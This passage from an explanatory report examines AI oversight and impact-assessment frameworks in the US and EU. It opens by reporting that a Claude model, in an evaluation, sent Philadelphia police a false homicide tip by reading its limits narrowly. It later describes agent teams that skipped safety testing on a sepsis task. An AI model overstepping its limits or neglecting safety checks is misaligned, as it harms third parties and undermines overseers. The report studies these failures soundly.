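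Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not prohibited submitting forms. Whether the model could submit a tip therefore depended on how it interpreted "destructive". A technical block on submitting forms would have removed the need for interpretation. IMDA's guidance would normally require a person to approve a message to an outside organisation.

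Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The practical damage seems to have been small, because the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and the other cases found so far as having "minimal real-world impact". But Anthropic's oversight did not limit the damage in this case. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or directed suspicion at someone who lived nearby.

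Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Assessors could not have named this family before the test, because the pages were random. They could still have listed the owners and users of any website with a form, and considered how a false submission might affect them. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

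### What developers check and what they skip

Software developers were among the first people to oversee agents as part of their daily work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

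Much of the oversight took place before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They also split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. Some put a lot of effort into these settings, while others kept the defaults.

The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Most never actively looked at its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. Some noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through did not work well. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

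Developers did most of their checking at the end, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One developer approved every line of code for a larger system that other people relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change several places, which meant reviewing everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts that the developers used.

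| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Rely on tests that the code passes | The tests may miss the fault, especially if the agent wrote them |
| Skim the results and the agent's summary | A subtle error looks normal at a glance |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

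The last shortcut is the most worrying because it reduces checking where the reviewer knows least. One developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents do not make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, given how much code the developers had to review, but the interviews do not show how many errors got through. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. As of late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is now much more to review at the end if a developer skips the monitoring. The city's officers would be in an even weaker position if they had no equivalent of an automatic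 test to check whether a letter to a tenant is right.

### When agents work in teams

Organisations can also divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Among the 100 test patients, meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

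In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's programs caught. With two of the older models, the gap was about five points or less.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Using another AI model to read the transcripts, they found that agents in teams less often tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random,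 this figure does not prove that these differences caused the gap.

A second task, recommending news articles, involved a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score compared with an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
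|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmer agents, responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any part of it. Appointing a lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task, but on the news task the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Combining a lead with a written specification was the most reliable approach across both tasks. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

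Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and their safety lead was an AI agent, so the results do not show what a human lead would achieve. They fit Gaube and colleagues' concern that two human overseers may each leave a problem to the other. Suppose the city used one agent to read payslips, another to calculate benefits and a third to write letters, with a different officer checking each. If the first agent misread the wage, the second and third officers would find nothing wrong, because the calculation and the letter would match the data their agents had received. The city should make one officer responsible for the whole case, with access to the original payslip and the power to correct any step.

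IMDA recommends testing agents both individually and together, and the experiments support this. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, at three points. The city could not predict how its team of agents would behave from tests of a single agent, or from another organisation's results on a different task.

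## What organisations do when the frameworks are voluntary

Organisations that follow a voluntary framework need not publish their impact assessments, so outsiders cannot count them all, but they can study what developers choose to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers had released with foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results.

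| Dimension | Reports with no evaluation | Share of 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 171 | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 83% |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 125 | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% |
| Environmental costs and emissions | 109 | 59% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |

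Overall, two-thirds of the possible entries (873 of 1,302) were blank. Sensitive content had the best coverage. One interviewee said this was because companies worry about damage to their reputation and corporate risk management already covers toxic outputs.

The paper also covers 248 sources published after the models' release, mostly from third parties such as academics. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 points, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own. The developers' average counts each impact they left out as a zero, while third-party studies are included only if they evaluated something. Without those zeros, the paper's counts imply an average of about 1.8 for developers. Developers therefore report in less detail than third parties, but more than half of the gap comes from the impacts they leave out.

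Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps. The researchers found no third-party evaluations of data workers' conditions, which are hard to study unless the developer discloses whom it hired and where.

Reporting on bias and the environment has also declined. Meta, for example, described its bias evaluations in detail for its early language models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. One interviewee said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies reported nothing.

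Reuel and colleagues recorded whether developers reported an evaluation but did not assess its quality. Some members of the research coalition had worked on models in the sample, and one adviser's funders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as public agencies. The study also covers models before anyone puts them to a particular use, so it does not show how many deployers assess impacts or appoint overseers. Gaps in developers' reporting still affect deployers, though. If the city's fraud tool uses a foundation model to read letters in several languages, the city needs to know whether the model reads some languages worse than others, but about two-thirds of the reports contain no results on unequal performance.

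### Reasons to adopt a framework

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Governments and customers can give organisations such reasons without making a framework compulsory.

#### Legal defences

Texas offers companies a legal defence under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 according to Bloomberg Government's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). The law's prohibitions include intentional discrimination and AI meant to incite self-harm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure.

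A company can avoid liability if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), names the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI but also accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks. The AI RMF itself would presumably qualify, but it is less clear what substantial compliance means when NIST lets each organisation choose from the framework's list of outcomes.

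The defence is a fairly weak incentive, because a company needs it only if it might otherwise be liable. If a tool wrongly flags newcomers three times as often as other people but nobody intended that, the company may not have broken the Texas ban on discrimination. Even where the law does apply, the defence is worth at most $10,000 a year to a company that puts its chance of a single $200,000 penalty at 5% a year. That would pay for 250 hours of review at $40 an hour, while the oversight that the city specified for its fraud tool needs about 1,700 hours.

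Colorado's AI Act went further by requiring deployers to use reasonable care, which they could show by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). But the governor signed a repeal on 14 May 2026, before these duties took effect, so nobody can tell whether they would have changed what companies did.

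Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and provides for transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessment, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. An applicant may therefore learn more about an automated decision, while the company has less reason to assess the harm beforehand.

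#### Contracts and certificates

Customers can demand documents that no law requires. This matters a great deal in government, where Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which US agencies gave details. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for those agencies, gives them a list of things to cover when they buy AI, including the system's known limits, the origin of its data, testing in real-world conditions, and monitoring after the contract begins. OMB also warns agencies to make sure vendors have not trained a system on the data used to test it.

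A contract works only if the buyer knows what to ask for. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, called on agencies to collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. A city that buys one fraud tool every ten years has even fewer purchases to learn from.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate saves a buyer some of the work of checking how an organisation manages AI. Auditors of management systems usually read an organisation's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow them. They return for shorter checks while the certificate lasts. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to have a process for assessing a system's consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and to record the results. If the city applied for a certificate, the auditor could ask to see the fraud tool's impact assessment,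 and ask who had approved it and when the city last updated it.

The auditor would not normally re-examine hundreds of flagged files to count the honest applicants. A city that wrongly stopped 560 payments a year could still pass the audit if it had assessed that risk, accepted it under its own risk tolerance and kept its records in order.

#### The White House Accord

The US administration has also sought a voluntary agreement with AI companies, and unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. That day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

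Outside audits can make voluntary commitments more credible. But if a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient to keep the contract. An agreement with AI companies also doesn't cover the many other organisations that use their models.

### What US federal agencies must do

Federal agencies have less choice, because OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It defines this as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB also lists 15 groups of uses that it presumes to be high-impact. One includes detecting fraud against government services, so a federal version of the city's tool would be presumed high-impact.

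An agency official can take a use out of the high-impact class by explaining in writing why it does not meet the definition. When the fraud tool's flags stopped payments by themselves, they were plainly the principal basis for the stops. Under the city's later specification, an officer has to confirm each flag, so an official could argue that the officer's judgement is now the principal basis. The tool would then escape the minimum practices, including the impact assessment, even though the officers in the example confirm 40% of the wrong flags and the tool clearly still affects who loses money. OMB partly guards against this by stating that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

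For high-impact uses, OMB requires seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | An agency without access to the model can test it by querying it |
| Impact assessment | Complete one before deployment and update it | The agency sets the schedule for updates |
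| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically | Where feasible |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the specific system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Ensure oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases" | A fail-safe only when practicable and consistent with existing practices |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When appropriate |
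| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | Where appropriate |

The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process and cover the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment. The official who accepts the risk must then read any reviewer's comments and sign. An investigator can later see from the signature who accepted the risk, which partly addresses the worry that the nearest operator will take the blame.

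OMB is much less specific about the overseers, setting no minimum review time and no share of errors that they must catch. GAO also compared OMB's government-wide guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, and found that as of January 2026 it did not fully address eight of them.

Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver needs a new certification every year, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes information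 on waivers in the reporting.

### The agencies' record

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classed 445, or 12.3%, as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The totals are uncertain. Government Executive puts growth since 2024 at 105% and Brookings puts it at 69%, because they start from different 2024 totals.

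FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell in categories presumed to be high-impact. Agencies rebutted the presumption in about a fifth of cases (110 of 555) if all 445 high-impact uses came from those categories, and in a larger share if some did not.

Many of these decisions relied on the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. Canada's directive takes roughly that approach, since it also covers systems that only support a decision.

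Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had earlier classed as affecting rights or safety, 85% were high-impact under the new definition. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and upgraded eight.

In August 2026 the government's human resources agency, OPM, encouraged a similar reading for hiring. It advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). However, OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible only if the AI is not a principal basis for the decision, which depends on how much the recruiter relies on its ranking.

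Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to carry out the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded when reporters asked about their progress.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
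| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use, and had not met every requirement for another |
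| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no update and did not reply |

Reclassifying a use can be legitimate. The two uses that Energy reclassified were general office assistants from Microsoft, which most people would not expect to be classed with a system that helps diagnose cancer. An outsider would have to read each written justification to judge whether the change was sensible or merely convenient.

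Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one, at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. This may be because reclassification is easier. A waiver covers a system that the agency admits is risky, and an official has to renew it every year, whereas a use that is no longer classed as high-impact no longer has to follow any of the seven practices.

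Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required risk information. Its figures come from inventories agencies had prepared by early 2026, so some agencies may have filled the gaps by the April deadline, as Veterans Affairs did. An empty field may also mean that an agency tested a system but did not report the test. Even so, agencies had a year's notice, and many of the practices resembled those the previous administration had ordered in March 2024.

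### The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, as well as which groups the system may affect and how it may harm them. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

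The deployer then notifies the national authority that supervises the market. Public bodies also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. The city would therefore have to tell someone outside the city government about the newcomers and the six-week wait, which the AI RMF does not require.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as employment, education and access to essential services do not start until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment entered into force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will cover systems already on the market when they start only if someone substantially modifies those systems afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by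 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

Suppose the city were in the EU and had started using its tool in 2026. Even with officers reviewing every flag, it should expect 28 households a year to lose their homes, or about 100 between the start of 2027 and August 2030. Until then, Article 27 would not require the city to document any of these losses, though an assessment would not prevent all of them.

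Digital rights groups object to the delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, argues that it gives developers a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline. The groups welcome the survival of Article 27 but worry about a change to it. To avoid duplication, deployers can now refer to the assessment that EU data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data, as long as it covers everything in Article 27. But the groups say that organisations tend to concentrate on data security in such assessments. The city could confirm that its payslips were stored safely and overlook the harm done by the rule that a flag stops the rent money.

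Developers can also decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. They still have to register it, but EDRi points out that the public entry no longer has to give their reasons. Researchers will be able to count these decisions, as Brookings did in the United States, but not judge whether they were justified.

In 2025 the European Commission was preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment. A good template would considerably help a small city with no legal department to interpret Article 27, though a poorly designed one could reduce the assessment to filling in a form.

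### Flexible frameworks and binding rules

| | AI RMF | M-25-21 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess impacts | Nobody, unless another rule or contract requires it | Federal agencies, for high-impact AI | Public bodies and some companies, for high-risk AI |
| Who classifies the system | The organisation | The agency | The developer, at first |
| Independent review of the assessment | Optional | By someone in the agency outside the development team | Not required |
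| Who outside can learn of it | Nobody, unless the organisation publishes | OMB, and the public through the inventory | The supervising authority, and the public through a summary for public bodies |
| Start | January 2023 | April 2026 | December 2027, or August 2030 for older systems in public bodies |

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary frameworks. Organisations have been able to use the AI RMF since January 2023, nearly five years before the AI Act's first high-risk duties apply. Orrick attributes the EU's delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. Such difficulties matter much less when nobody faces a fine for misreading a requirement. A single voluntary framework can also suit a hospital, a bank and a city without a separate law for each.

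NIST can revise a framework without a legislative vote. This helps when technology changes, as it has with AI agents, but the same freedom lets a government remove material, and the White House has already told NIST to delete several subjects. Binding rules have also proved less stable than their supporters hoped. Colorado repealed its law and the EU postponed its own, both before the main duties applied.

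Critics of voluntary frameworks argue that an organisation sets its own risk tolerance, assesses its own work and can keep the result private. The federal record suggests that a binding rule does not solve the first two problems. Agencies decide which of their uses are high-impact, and both the official who accepts the risk and the independent reviewer work for the agency. The rule does let outsiders see more. Brookings could count the downgrades and missing fields because agencies had to publish them, and reporters could then ask the Department of Energy about two particular tools. A company that quietly reclassified a system under the AI RMF would leave no public record of the change.

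Publication might also make organisations more cautious about what they write. An honest assessment could help a claimant in court or embarrass a minister, so an official may prefer vague wording. New Zealand's government withheld the list of harms from its chatbot assessment on similar grounds. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report in good faith. That seems reasonable for developers who disclose a risk early, provided it does not also protect them from claims by the people they harm.

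### Missing evidence on harm

Reuel and colleagues scored reports, Brookings counted fields in an inventory, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors sample records. These methods assess documentation, but they don't measure how many people an AI system wrongly denied money, work or care, or whether that number fell after an organisation adopted a framework.

An organisation with better documentation can easily cause more harm. Suppose one city has a complete impact assessment and two trained overseers, but wrongly stops 560 payments a year. Another city of the same size has no documentation, but an officer always speaks to the applicant before stopping a payment, and the city wrongly stops only 100 a year. Every measure above would rank the first city higher.

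A simple comparison of organisations with and without a framework would be misleading. Those that adopt one may have been more careful to begin with, which would make the framework look more effective than it is, or they may run the most dangerous systems, which would make it look less effective.

The April 2026 deadline offers a better opportunity, because every agency with a high-impact use faced it on the same day. An agency could take random samples of decisions from the year before and the year after, and have independent specialists check them without knowing their dates. If it sampled 1,000 decisions from each year and wrongful refusals fell from 10% to 7%, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. The agency would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new version of the software. It could do this partly by checking whether similar decisions made without AI had improved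 as much over the same period.
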